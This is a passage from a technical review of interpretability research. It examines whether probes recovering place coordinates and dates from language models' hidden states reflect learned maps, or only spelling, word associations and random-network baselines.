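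For the film reviews, now with 1,000 sentences and 100 random copies, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the random copies, although the later layers showed a rising trend. For part-of-speech tags, only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat a predictor that always gives the most common tag. The authors add that the other layers do contain grammatical information. Much of it is available from the token embeddings and remains after passing through random layers.

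The number to report is therefore how much higher the trained model scores than copies of it with random weights. This difference can be statistically significant but small. It also does not distinguish a map from anything else the model gains in training, such as word associations.

### Tidy features in random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used sparse autoencoders to test whether random networks contain anything that looks like a concept. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few "latents" out of many thousands, in the hope that each latent stands for one recognisable thing. To grade a latent, a large language model reads the texts that activate it most and writes a description. The model then uses the description to judge whether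 the tokens marked in other texts activate the latent.

Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with copies that had entirely random weights, copies that kept only the trained embeddings, and the models as they were before the first training step. The grades for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions did worse in the smallest. Another control gave a token a new random vector each time it appeared, which lowered the grades to about chance. The random networks' grades therefore seem to have depended on each token having a consistent vector.

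In random networks, latents tended to respond to one or very few tokens at every depth. In trained networks, they responded to a wider range of tokens in the later layers. A latent that responds only to the token "shire" is easy to describe and gets a high grade, even though no learning was needed to produce it.

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, report a result that seems to support the opposite conclusion. They reduce every number in a hidden state to its sign. For a concept such as "emotion", they take up to 50 example tokens and find the position in the vector whose sign best separates these from the rest of the vocabulary. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and they count a concept as discoverable at 0.75 or above. They repeat the procedure on one random-weight copy of each of three models.

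| Model | Mean score, trained | Mean score, random | Discoverable in the random copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

With 50 tokens and 2,560 positions to choose from, the best position will score about 0.63 even if every sign is random, so that is the chance level here rather than 0.5. The random copies of Qwen and Gemma scored no higher. A search without labels found no features in either, and in the random copy of Mistral it found only one, which responded to the seemingly unrelated words "widely", "itched" and "installed".

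The two results are consistent because the methods depend on different properties of the network. An autoencoder latent can get a good grade by detecting one token, and random weights keep tokens distinct. The sign method works only if different tokens with related meanings, such as "joy" and "grief", have something in common. In a random network they have nothing in common, because random weights don't group tokens by meaning.

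Word categories become detectable early in training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracks 35 of them through the training of Pythia-160M. Before the first step, the typical probe was close to its random baselines. Every category emerged between steps 128 and 1,000, most at step 256. By step 512, the median lead over the chance threshold was 0.170, more than half of the final 0.272. Pythia trains for 143,000 steps, so even a very early checkpoint can be a poor substitute for an untrained network.

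### What to expect for places and dates

No published study seems to have tested a fully random transformer on place coordinates, and there appears to be no random-weights test of any kind for dates. The closest test is the third experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which uses Gurnee and Tegmark's world places and Pythia-160M. It keeps the trained embeddings, randomises the layers above them 100 times, and averages the hidden states over all the tokens of a name.

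The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. That score comes from training and word associations, not from random weights. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered the score to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained layers scored slightly higher than the random ones, and by the last layer the gap was about 25 standard deviations. The paper interprets this as confirmation that the model learns to encode spatial information beyond what the embeddings contain.

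That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, the standard deviation measures the spread among the random networks, which may be tiny. If their scores varied by 0.004, a lead of 25 standard deviations would be only 0.1 in R². Second, the random layers lowered the score from 0.45 to 0.38, so a layer that passed the embeddings on unchanged would also have beaten them. The trained layers have to score above 0.45 to show that they add geographic information. Llama-2-7B's score of 0.88 leaves far more room for such a gain, but its lead over random layers is unmeasured.

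A fully random transformer should score above zero on the same names, because the names share tokens. Names that include a state or province would help most, since "Iowa's Dallas County" shares several tokens with the names of its Iowan neighbours. The score should probably stay below the 0.45 of the trained embeddings, at least in a model of that size, because with random weights, tokens absent from the probe's training data can't help its predictions. The score is an estimate of how much can be predicted from spelling alone, which Garg measures more directly from the letters. It would also depend on the readout. With Gurnee and Tegmark's last-token readout, a random network's vector would mostly encode "County" and only faintly "Iowa".

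The first few random layers might help a last-token probe a little, because attention brings in information from earlier tokens, but later layers should add nothing. The steady rise in probe performance that Gurnee and Tegmark found through the first half of Llama-2 would therefore be hard to get from random weights.

The rise with model size is less secure. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, used the same places and found that scores grow steadily from tiny models upwards, in families from GPT-2 to Llama-2. But larger models also have longer vectors, which make tokens easier to tell apart even when the vectors are random. The chance similarity between unrelated names falls from 0.036 at 768 dimensions to 0.011 at the 8,192 dimensions of the largest Llama-2. Godey and colleagues tried to rule out this effect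 by joining each vector to a copy of itself, which made the scores slightly worse. For a ridge probe, however, doubling a vector is exactly the same as halving λ, so this test can't show what extra dimensions with new content would do. Testing an untrained network of each size would show that, but they did not include one.

For dates, the score to expect from a random network depends on the dataset. The name of a historical figure is short, and the network could use only hints such as "Pope" or "Gaius". A newspaper headline contains whole words, and one such as "Brexit" narrows the date to a few years. An untrained network would probably do best on headlines, provided the probe reads the average of the tokens and not just the last one.

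## How much of a location is given away by the spelling of its name?

Place names carry traces of the languages of the people who coined them. Names in "-pur" cluster in India, names in "-grad" in the Slavic countries, and names in "-ville" in France and in places that French or English speakers settled. Other names include part of the location, such as a state ("Iowa's Dallas County"), a borough or a street number. A probe could use these clues to predict location even if the model had learned nothing about the places themselves. Researchers can measure how much the spelling gives away by predicting location from the letters alone, without a language model.

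The usual tool is the character n-gram, a run of *n* consecutive letters. "Jodhpur" contains 15 runs of two to four letters, including "dh", "pur" and "hpur". A regression on n-grams gives each run one weight for latitude and another for longitude, then predicts a name's coordinates by adding up the weights of its runs. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the predictor uses only "pur" and four training names contain it.

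| Name | Latitude | Longitude |
|---|---|---|
| Jaipur | 26.9 | 75.8 |
| Kanpur | 26.4 | 80.3 |
| Nagpur | 21.1 | 79.1 |
| Udaipur | 24.6 | 73.7 |
| Average, used for any new name with "pur" | 24.8 | 77.2 |
| Jodhpur, true position | 26.2 | 73.0 |

The prediction for Jodhpur is about 450 km off but in the right country. The same rule puts Kuala Lumpur in India, about 3,500 km from its true position, although "Lumpur" is Malay for mud. Other n-grams could correct that error if, for example, the training names included Kuala Terengganu.

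Adding more n-grams doesn't help when two places have the same name. Paris in France and Paris in Texas have identical n-gram counts, so any rule based on those counts gives them the same position. For Moscow in Russia and Moscow in Idaho, the single guess with the smallest squared error is the midpoint of their coordinates, about 51° N, 40° W, in the North Atlantic. Writing "Idaho's Moscow" solves the problem, because other Idaho entries in the training data also contain the state's name. A language model given only the word "Moscow" faces the same ambiguity as the regression.

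Shared place names are common. *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* (2026) found that 17% of the 51,249 place names in a database belong to more than one place. Of the US names, 56% recur within the country. Gurnee and Tegmark found 31 Washington Counties when they built their US dataset. They dropped duplicate city and county names unless one place had at least twice the population of the next largest.

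### How well letters predict origin

Spelling can narrow down a location even within a small country. For the blog post *Modeling Swiss Toponyms with NLP*, a Swiss German speaker trained a neural network on the letters of about 33,500 Swiss place names to test a hunch that names ending in "-ikon" are found around Zürich and those ending in "-igen" farther west. The network placed an invented "Zwinglikon" between Schaffhausen, St. Gallen and Zürich, and an invented "Zwingligen" closer to Bern. Given "Marseille", it predicted the French-speaking lower Valais. The post has no error figures, but the invented names are a useful check because the network can't have memorised locations for them.

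Adams and McKenzie (2018), in *Crowdsourcing the Character of a Place*, measured accuracy on 3.9 million names from the GeoNames database. Their character-level network picked the right country out of 39 for 70.2% of the test names. Methods that treat whole words as units reached about 50%, because few words recur from one place name to another. For 98 states and provinces, the network was right 29.3% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. These figures may be somewhat too high, because GeoNames lists several names for one place, in several languages and scripts. If "Vienna" was in the training data and "Vienne" in the test data, "Vienne" would have been easy to classify.

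High accuracy at locating places from the spelling of their names also needs a baseline. Dalvean (2023), in *A Stochastic Analysis of the Linguistic Provenance of English Place Names*, trained classifiers to tell 18,799 English place names from those of ten other lands, one land at a time. Most of the inputs recorded the first four and last four letters of each name. Accuracy averaged 92%, with 98% for Ancient Rome and 82% for Scotland. But England supplies so many of the names that always answering "England" would score 92% against Rome and 82% against Scotland. The results for France (91%) and Sweden (94%) are much better evidence, because those samples are about as large as the English one. Dalvean also removed all names that occur in more than one country and all names of more than one word, which makes the task easier than classifying an unfiltered list of places.

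Personal names are harder to classify. In *What's in a name?*, Konstantopoulos (2007) tried to identify the language of nearly 15,000 professional footballers' names from 13 options, using nationality as the correct answer and removing accent marks. The average F-score, which combines precision and recall, was 60% for full names and 50% for surnames alone. The score was 84% for Polish names and 38% for Norwegian names. Naming customs also change over time, so a historical figure's name may hint at a period, though these results cover only language.

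### Floor, ceiling and headroom

None of these accuracies can be subtracted from the R² of a probe. Garg puts spelling on the same scale. Let *T* be the target, such as latitude, let *O* be some restricted information about the input, and let *I* be the full input. The floor and the ceiling are the best R² that any predictor could reach from *O* and from *I*:

$$\text{floor} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

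The top of each fraction is the spread in *T* that remains, on average, among inputs with the same *O* or the same *I*. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and *U* is the share of it that a probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

A probe that only matches the floor has a *U* of 0, and one that scores below it has a negative *U*.

The ceiling matters because a low score can mean that the data contained little information. Garg shows this with small transformers that pool the results of simulated studies, where the floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. When the simulated data became noisier, the probe's R² for one internal quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. *U* went from 0.78 to 0.82, so the model was extracting about the same share of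 the available information.

For place names, *O* is the count of every run of two to four characters, and *I* is the string exactly as Llama-2 received it. Under the strict definitions, there would be almost no headroom, because the n-gram counts nearly always identify the name, so a perfect predictor could do as well from *O* as from *I*. Garg accepts this and uses a more practical floor, the held-out R² of the best regression that one can learn from the n-grams of the probe's own training names. The candidates are a ridge regression on the raw counts, and a neural network and two ensembles of decision trees on the counts compressed to 1,024 dimensions. Garg chooses among them using a validation set taken from the training names.

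The ceiling cannot be estimated in the same way, because locating an unrelated town takes knowledge from outside the labelled names. Garg therefore sets it to 1, the highest possible value. If the true ceiling is lower, a positive *U* is too small. For example, if shared names lowered the ceiling for world places to 0.95, the 7B model's *U* would be 0.80 instead of 0.70. A better way of reading the spelling would raise the floor and lower *U*, so the figures could be too low or too high.

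| Dataset | Spelling floor | Probe R², 7B | *U*, 7B | Probe R², 70B | *U*, 70B | 95% interval of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.59–0.62 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.44–0.48 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | −0.17 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.29–0.37 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.59–0.62 |
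| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.05–0.28 |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.43–0.47 |

The probe scores are those published by Gurnee and Tegmark. For world places, the calculation gives (0.881 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or about 0.70, for the 7B model and (0.911 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or about 0.77, for the 70B model.

The 7B probe has an R² of 0.79 on both the historical figures and entertainment datasets. Letters alone reach 0.60 for the year a person died but only 0.16 for the year a song, film or book came out, so the same probe score is much stronger evidence on the entertainment dataset. The floor there may be low partly because Gurnee and Tegmark kept all of a creator's works on the same side of the data split, so a regression can't learn from one Stephen King novel roughly when the others appeared. The interval around 0.16 is wide, but even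 at its upper end the 7B probe recovers 71% of the headroom.

Among the dated material, headlines give the weakest result. A regression on character n-grams scores 0.45 and the 7B probe scores 0.56, so counting word fragments is enough to get most of the 7B model's score. The 70B model does clearly better, closing about half the gap between the n-gram baseline and a perfect score.

### Why New York fails and the world does not

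Many names in the New York dataset include a borough or a number, which Garg suggests is why the floor is so high. In Manhattan, for instance, street numbers increase from south to north, so "125" in a station's name is a clue to its latitude.

The 70B model's score of 0.36 lies inside the interval around the floor, and the 7B model's 0.22 lies below it. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the largest model does relatively best on this dataset and speculated that large enough models could form detailed maps of single cities. The scores are also consistent with a larger model making better use of borough names and numbers.

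These results don't show that the model lacks a map of New York, either. A model that encoded a rough street map but not the values of numbers could also get 0.36. To distinguish these possibilities, one could train a single probe on the n-grams and the hidden state together and measure how much it improves on the n-grams alone. Garg uses this method, called conditional probing, on the simulated studies. The joint probe should score well above 0.33 if the hidden states contain a street map, and about 0.33 if they contain only boroughs and numbers.

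The problem with New York is more severe for other probes. Probes trained to detect a chat user's age, gender, education and economic status from a model's hidden states reach accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98 on role-played conversations, but Garg gets 0.92 to 0.98 from the wording alone.

At world scale, spelling predicts a place's location much less accurately than probes of the model do. Spelling can suggest that a name is Spanish, but "San José" might be in Costa Rica, California or the Philippines. The n-gram regression leaves 39% of the variance unexplained, against 12% for the 7B probe and 9% for the 70B probe. The 7B probe's root mean squared error is therefore a little over half that of the spelling predictor. Garg concludes that most of what remains after accounting for spelling reflects information beyond the names. That information needn't be a map, though, since knowing the right country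 for each place would produce a similar improvement.

The 0.61 for the world also reflects two kinds of clue, because some names came with a state or province, which is a far better clue than an ending like "-pur". Similarly, the US dataset includes zip codes, whose first digit runs from 0 in the north-east to 9 on the Pacific coast. A floor for only the names without such additions would probably be lower, and would show how much the endings contribute by themselves.

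### Capitals, hints and random tokens

Gurnee and Tegmark computed no spelling baseline, but they altered the input in several ways and scored the probes again, which gives some evidence of what the probes detect.

Gurnee and Tegmark wrote some of the names entirely in capitals, which lowered the probe's scores. An n-gram count that ignores case would be the same for "JODHPUR" as for "Jodhpur", so a model that merely passed the letters along should be unaffected. But a language model receives tokens, and capitals break a name into different ones. Gurnee and Tegmark think this interferes with the early layers, where the model combines the tokens of a name. One would expect the drop if the model has to recognise the place, but also if the probe relied on a familiar final token such as "pur", because capitals remove that token too.

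Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores more than writing it in capitals did, even though the tokens leave the name unchanged. Before the first layer, the last token's vector is the same with or without them, so the drop must happen as the layers mix in information from earlier tokens. This suggests that the scores depend heavily on what the model computes from the whole input. But the same interference could also blur a spelling clue in that vector, so we can't tell from this test which kind of information was lost.

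The US and New York datasets were tested with prompts that included the question of where in the US or in New York City the place was, to clear up ambiguous names such as "City Hall". This made little or no difference, so confusion with places elsewhere is unlikely to be the main reason for the low New York scores.

Gurnee and Tegmark did not compare "Iowa's Dallas County" with the original order, "Dallas County, Iowa". Rearranging the name hardly changes its n-gram counts, so the spelling baseline can make full use of the state name in either order.

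### Is the floor fair?

Using the n-gram regression as a floor treats all the variance that spelling could explain as explained by spelling. But the regression learns its rules from tens of thousands of labelled names, and a language model may not have learned those rules. A model could learn the position of every Indian city from travel guides without picking up any pattern in "-pur", and it would still get no credit for the part of the variance that "-pur" predicts.

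Subtracting the full score that Garg gets from raw letters, an R² of 0.61 for places and 0.60 for year of death, probably understates what a model's later layers add. Barenholtz reports lower scores for linear probes on Llama-2-7B's input embeddings, before the first layer. A probe on the last token of a place name gets 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude, and averaging the embeddings of all the name's tokens raises these to 0.53 and 0.60. For year of death, the corresponding scores are 0.31 and 0.52. The embeddings score lower than raw letters even though they are learned in training and carry more than spelling, so some of the spelling rules behind Garg's scores are apparently hard for a linear probe to get from them. The comparison is inexact because the test names differ slightly and Garg's regression was free to be nonlinear.

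The floor also has an advantage over the probe because it uses the whole string, while the probe uses only the last token's vector. This may matter little for a place name once the layers have combined its tokens, but a headline can run to a dozen words. When Gurnee and Tegmark put a period after each headline and probed that token instead, the scores improved notably, perhaps because a summary of the sentence forms there. The *U* of 0.21 for headlines therefore depends partly on which token they probed.

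A more serious worry is that *U* could err in the opposite direction. Garg's regression has roughly 30,000 training names for the world and uses no run longer than four characters. Llama-2's training text came to 2 trillion tokens and must have contained far more place names. The model could therefore have learned fine distinctions, such as "-ikon" against "-igen", that appear in too few of the labelled names for a regression to learn. For a Swiss village that the training text barely mentioned, the model's hidden state might still point to Zürich because of the ending, and *U* would count the success as going beyond spelling.

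Spelling is less of a concern for Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset than for a list of hamlets, because they kept only places whose Wikipedia articles people actually read. One could measure how much less by training a character-level network like that of Adams and McKenzie on millions of gazetteer names, leaving out the test places, and using its score as the baseline. Invented names would give a more direct answer. If a probe on Llama-2 put "Zwinglikon" near Zürich, the prediction must have come from the spelling, since no such place exists.

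## How much of the map is already in word associations?

A model can learn roughly where a town is from the words that appear around its name, whatever the name's spelling. Neighbouring places often appear in the same sentence, as Memphis and Nashville do. Places can also share vocabulary without ever appearing together, because texts about them mention the same languages, governments, crops and weather. A common measure of association is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words *i* and *j* occur near each other with how often they would if their positions were independent:

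$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

Pointwise mutual information is positive for words that occur together more often than chance would predict and negative for words that do so less often. Static embeddings such as GloVe and Word2Vec in effect compress a huge table of these values into a few hundred numbers per word, so any map in them must come from word associations.

### Maps from newspapers

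Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tried to draw a map of 50 large American cities from newspaper text. They used latent semantic analysis, which counts how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compresses the counts into a vector of 300 numbers per word. Two cities get similar vectors if their paragraphs use similar words, even if no paragraph mentions both. They computed the similarity of every pair of cities, then used multidimensional scaling, a standard algorithm, to place similar cities close together on a plane. They used the cities' real coordinates only at the end, to shift, rotate and stretch the result to fit the real map.

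The correlation between the two maps was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. The maps were crude, since these correlations correspond to only 28%, 18% and 8% of the variance. But they came from only three to five million words per newspaper, and the method had no labelled cities to learn from. One worry was that news reports often open with a city and its state, which would link Memphis to Nashville through "Tennessee". Louwerse and Zwaan therefore also counted how often the city names occurred within four or five words of each other in a trillion words of web text, which gave a correlation of 0.32. In *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012), Louwerse and Benesh applied the approach to *The Lord of the Rings* and recovered the layout of Middle-earth.

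Labels improve the results a great deal. Recchia and Louwerse (2014), in *Grounding the Ungrounded*, first raised the average correlation for the three newspapers to 0.66, mainly by leaving out short documents. They then supplied the true locations of 1,283 other American towns. For each of the 50 cities, they found the towns with the highest PMI, discarded geographic outliers, and averaged the coordinates of the rest. The correlation rose to between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on how many towns they used. This method resembles a modern probe, which also places a new name by its similarity to labelled ones. Part of the gain may have come from the text rather than the labels, since this experiment used the trillion-word collection.

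Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, trained regressions on Word2Vec vectors to predict facts about 260 countries and 1,645 cities, and tested them on places left out of the training data. For cities, distances computed from the predicted coordinates correlated with true distances at 0.88, while similarities between the raw vectors correlated with distance at only 0.45 in absolute value. The raw vectors put Mexican and Spanish cities too close together, and German and Spanish cities too far apart. So the regression could recover location well from vectors whose similarities only loosely matched geography. For countries the figures were 0.49 and 0.36, but the regression had 1,000 inputs and only about 156 training examples.

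The regression predicted latitude and longitude better than any other numerical facts about countries. It also did well on telephone codes, which follow geography (numbers starting with 2 are mostly African), but did worse than a constant guess on ISO numeric country codes, which follow the alphabet. A regression that could extract any number from any vector would have predicted both sets of codes. It wrongly placed Nauru and French Polynesia in the Indian Ocean instead of the Pacific. Gupta and colleagues suspect that this is because the Seychelles and Mauritius, which are in the Indian Ocean, serve as the prototypes of a beautiful island.

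*Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings* (Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues, 2017) compared many kinds of static vectors on the same cities. It fitted a linear map from each set of vectors to points on a sphere, using 124 cities, and tested the map on 316 others. The average error ranged from 1,437 km for latent semantic analysis to 3,776 km for the smallest GloVe vectors, against about 10,000 km for random vectors. Some sets of vectors were trained on far more text than others, but more text did not reliably reduce the error. The worst errors were mostly for cities that share a name with someone or something more famous, such as Kobe in Japan (Kobe Bryant) and Bismarck, North Dakota (Otto von Bismarck), because a static vector averages over all of a name's uses.

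Word2Vec had also been competitive with five language models in the study by Liétard and colleagues, so by 2021 there was good evidence that a probe could get a rough world map from word associations.

### Frequency, not directions

Text can convey geography by stating it, as in "Oakland is east of San Francisco", or by mentioning nearby places together. Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020), in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, separated the two by writing artificial texts about invented maps. Each map had 20 cities, named A to T, in a random, clustered or circular layout. The texts had 10,000 statements of the form either "A is north of B" or "A is near B". In one condition every statement was equally frequent, while in the other, statements about neighbouring cities were more frequent than those about distant ones.

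The study tested four standard methods, including GloVe and latent semantic analysis. When nearby cities appeared together more often than distant ones, the methods recovered the layout to a statistically significant degree in 23 of 24 cases, several of them almost perfectly. When all pairs of cities appeared together equally often, the methods succeeded in only 2 of 24 cases, although half of these cases used texts that gave the direction from every city to every other. The methods recovered the map mostly from how often cities were mentioned together, and made little use of the directions stated in the text.

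A fifth method did recover the maps from the evenly sampled texts. It stored every statement separately and treated two cities as similar if they had the same relations to the same third cities. The directions could therefore be used to recover the maps, but only by a method that kept track of which relation joined which pair. A transformer can in principle do that too, which gives it a possible source of geographic information that GloVe lacks.

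### Why co-occurrence produces a map

The waves that Karkada and colleagues derive for word vectors, which a linear probe can combine into coordinates, follow from their assumption that co-occurrence depends only on distance. With an allowance for how common each name is, the assumption reads:

$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j \, \tilde{C}(\mathrm{dist}(x_i, x_j))$$

Here $x_i$ is the position of place *i*, and $\tilde{C}$ is a function that typically falls with distance. They call this translation symmetry because moving both places by the same amount doesn't change the value of $\tilde{C}$. The PMI of two names then also depends only on distance.

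They then use an earlier result about static embeddings. If the vectors have enough dimensions, their principal components are approximately the eigenvectors of the PMI table. An eigenvector has one value per word, and multiplying it by the table only rescales it. For a table built from distances, the eigenvectors are the waves.

In a small invented example, five towns lie 10 km apart on a road, and the association between two towns halves with every 10 km between them. The table of associations has ones on its diagonal, 0.5 beside them, then 0.25, and so on, and it contains no coordinates. After centring, its leading component, the first wave, gives each town one number, and a linear fit converts these numbers to approximate positions along the road, in kilometres.

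| Town | True position (km) | Leading component | Fitted position (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.00 | 2.7 |
| B | 10 | −0.78 | 6.5 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 20.0 |
| D | 30 | 0.78 | 33.5 |
| E | 40 | 1.00 | 37.3 |

The first component alone, a single number per town, gives a fit with an R² of 0.96. It flattens towards the ends because it is half a wave rather than a straight line. The second component is the same on both sides of C, so it can't help with position, but the third, a faster wave, corrects the remaining errors.

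Slow waves also dominate the vectors. For points on a line whose association decays exponentially over a distance σ, Karkada and colleagues derive the size of the component with wavenumber *k*:

$$a(k) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 k^2}}$$

Components whose waves vary faster across the map are smaller. This helps a ridge probe predict coordinates, because its penalty discourages it from relying on small components. A coordinate changes steadily with location, so predicting it depends mostly on the large, slow components. Predicting a property that jumped from town to town would require the small ones.

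The shape the waves form depends on the subject. Months repeat, so their first two components are a sine and a cosine with one cycle per year, which together make a circle. Years don't repeat, so they form an open arc. Karkada and colleagues found both shapes in vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. In the Wikipedia vectors, the curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, whose heavy coverage sets those years apart from the others.

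The evidence for places is weaker. For the 48 contiguous US states, the researchers chose the decay distance by eye and compared maps of the leading components visually. The slow east–west and north–south patterns appeared in both static vectors and Gemma, but the researchers had to set aside Gemma's first component because it mostly separated state names with two tokens, such as "West Virginia", from the rest. The assumption can be only approximately true of places, since language and borders also affect which places are mentioned together, as the closeness of Mexican and Spanish cities in Word2Vec suggests.

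### Deleting the direct evidence

Word vectors can place the months in a circle, in the right order, without direct information about how often months appear together. Karkada and colleagues showed this by resetting all the month–month entries in the Wikipedia table to the values that independent words would have, then computing 1,000-dimensional vectors from the altered table. They left "May" out when finding the circle because of its other meanings. A table with only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words was also enough, but one with number words in place of the seasonal words was not.

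The explanation is that the time of year affects many words. "Ski" goes with December and "beach" with August, so each month has a place among the seasonal words even if no text ever mentions it with another month. In the model, a word *i* with its peak at time $t_i$ has the probability

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\bigl(1 + g(t - t_i)\bigr)$$

at time *t*, where *g* is largest at zero. With *N* such words, the leading eigenvalues of the table grow in proportion to *N*, while the deletion changes only 144 entries. For large *N* the deletion therefore hardly affects the leading components.

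This is consistent with the experiment with invented cities, in which the standard methods failed without informative co-occurrence between city names. Those texts contained almost nothing besides the names and the direction words, so they had no equivalent of "ski". Real texts about places contain many such words, so a map of places should survive the same deletion, although Karkada and colleagues tested only months.

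### Static vectors on the Llama-2 data

Barenholtz tested static vectors the same way as Llama-2, using a ridge probe and the names and train-test split from Gurnee and Tegmark. For each name, Barenholtz averaged the static vectors over its words and, separately, Llama-2's input embeddings over its tokens.

| Vectors | R², latitude | R², longitude | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
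| Word2Vec | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2-7B, input embeddings | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-2.8B, hidden states | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B, hidden states | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The static vectors score between 0.50 and 0.59 for places, averaged over the two coordinates. Llama-2's input embeddings do about as well, so the large gain comes from its layers. Each static method was scored only on names with at least one word in its vocabulary, which included 85 to 92% of the places.

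These scores are no higher than the 0.61 for places and 0.60 for year of death that Garg got from letters alone. Geographical association can't fully account for them, since an averaged vector also reveals recurring words such as "Iowa". fastText, the best of the three, builds its word vectors partly from runs of letters, so spelling may explain part of its lead. The averages are also a poor measure of how much information word associations contain. For example, the average for "Dallas County" mixes the Texan city with every county in the corpus.

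Barenholtz therefore added vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, a program that learns a vector for each Wikipedia article as well as for each word. Paris in France and Paris in Texas have separate articles, so they get different vectors, and these don't depend on how the names are spelled. The entity vectors scored 0.79 for places and 0.80 for year of death. On the names that have an entity vector, Pythia-2.8B scored 0.77 for latitude, 0.81 for longitude and 0.73 for year of death, and Llama-2-7B scored 0.89, 0.90 and 0.82.

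The entity vectors, which represent each article as a fixed list of 300 numbers, do about as well as Pythia on places and better on dates. They nearly match Llama-2-7B on dates, but on places Llama-2 leaves about half as much variance unexplained as the entity vectors do.

The comparison favours the entity vectors in one respect, because the program is told which Paris is meant, whereas a language model has to work that out from the tokens. The layers do achieve this, but it isn't a geographical achievement, so much of the gap between 0.5 and 0.88 could reflect the model identifying the place and retrieving its associations rather than arranging places on a map. The entity vectors also cover only 89% of the places and 63% of the figures, and every method scores 0.13 to 0.28 higher on the names they cover than on the rest.

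### Which words carry latitude and longitude?

In an early version of the paper, Barenholtz looked for ordinary words whose similarity to a city's name tracked the city's temperature. Among 86 cities, "dengue" and "coconut" were associated with warm cities (correlations of 0.62 and 0.61), and "chemist" and "physicist" with cold ones (−0.67 and −0.59). A search through 17,000 words would turn up correlations of about 0.4 by chance, so these are probably real. But they reflect more than the weather, because the cold cities on the list are disproportionately European and "chemist" marks a history of universities.

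A score using only two words, the similarity to "cold" minus the similarity to "warm", correlated with latitude at 0.61. No comparable score should work for longitude. Madrid and New York, for example, have nearly the same latitude, and words for heat or cold give no indication that an ocean separates them.

To test which words matter, Barenholtz took the GloVe vectors, removed the directions spanned by a category of words, and retrained the probe. On the early sample of 100 cities, removing country names lowered the R² for latitude from 0.71 to about 0.30. The current version of the paper repeats the test on 33,500 of Gurnee and Tegmark's places and uses a stricter comparison, against 200 random sets of words matched to the category for frequency and other properties.

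| Words removed | Drop in R², latitude | Matched words | Drop in R², longitude | Matched words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country names | 0.095 | 0.032 | 0.091 | 0.055 |
| Regions and continents | 0.053 | 0.022 | 0.037 | 0.032 |
| Climate and weather | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Compass directions | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.013 |

For longitude, only removing country names lowers the score significantly more than removing the matched words. Removing climate words or region names has a significant effect only for latitude, and removing words such as "north" and "east" has no significant effect for either coordinate. This fits the finding from the invented cities that static methods get little information from stated directions. But even the largest drop is below 0.1, far less than in the early sample, so the location signal must be spread over a great many words, as the theory of a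 shared hidden variable would predict.

### Subtracting the static vectors from the hidden states

Similar scores don't imply that two sets of vectors hold the same information. GloVe and Llama-2 could each explain half the variance using different information. Barenholtz tests for overlap by removing from the hidden states whatever the static vectors can predict.

The first step is to fit a ridge regression that predicts each training name's hidden state from its static vector. It doesn't use the coordinates or dates. With the static vectors stacked in a matrix *S*, the hidden states in *A* and the regression weights in *B*, the hidden states split into two parts:

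$$A = \underbrace{SB}_{\text{projection}} + \underbrace{(A - SB)}_{\text{residual}}$$

The projection is a linear function of the static vectors, so a linear probe can't recover anything from the projection that it couldn't recover from the static vectors. Subtracting the projection from the hidden states leaves the residual. A new linear probe, trained only on the residual, measures how much location information can still be decoded linearly.

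The score on the residual could drop for reasons other than shared structure, so Barenholtz adds two null tests. The first removes random directions from the hidden states until the same share of their variance is gone. If the score falls just as far, any removal of that size would have lowered it as much. The second repeats the whole procedure with the static vectors shuffled among the names, so that Cairo might get the vector for Lima. If the score again falls just as far, the drop comes from the regression and not from anything the two representations share for a given place.

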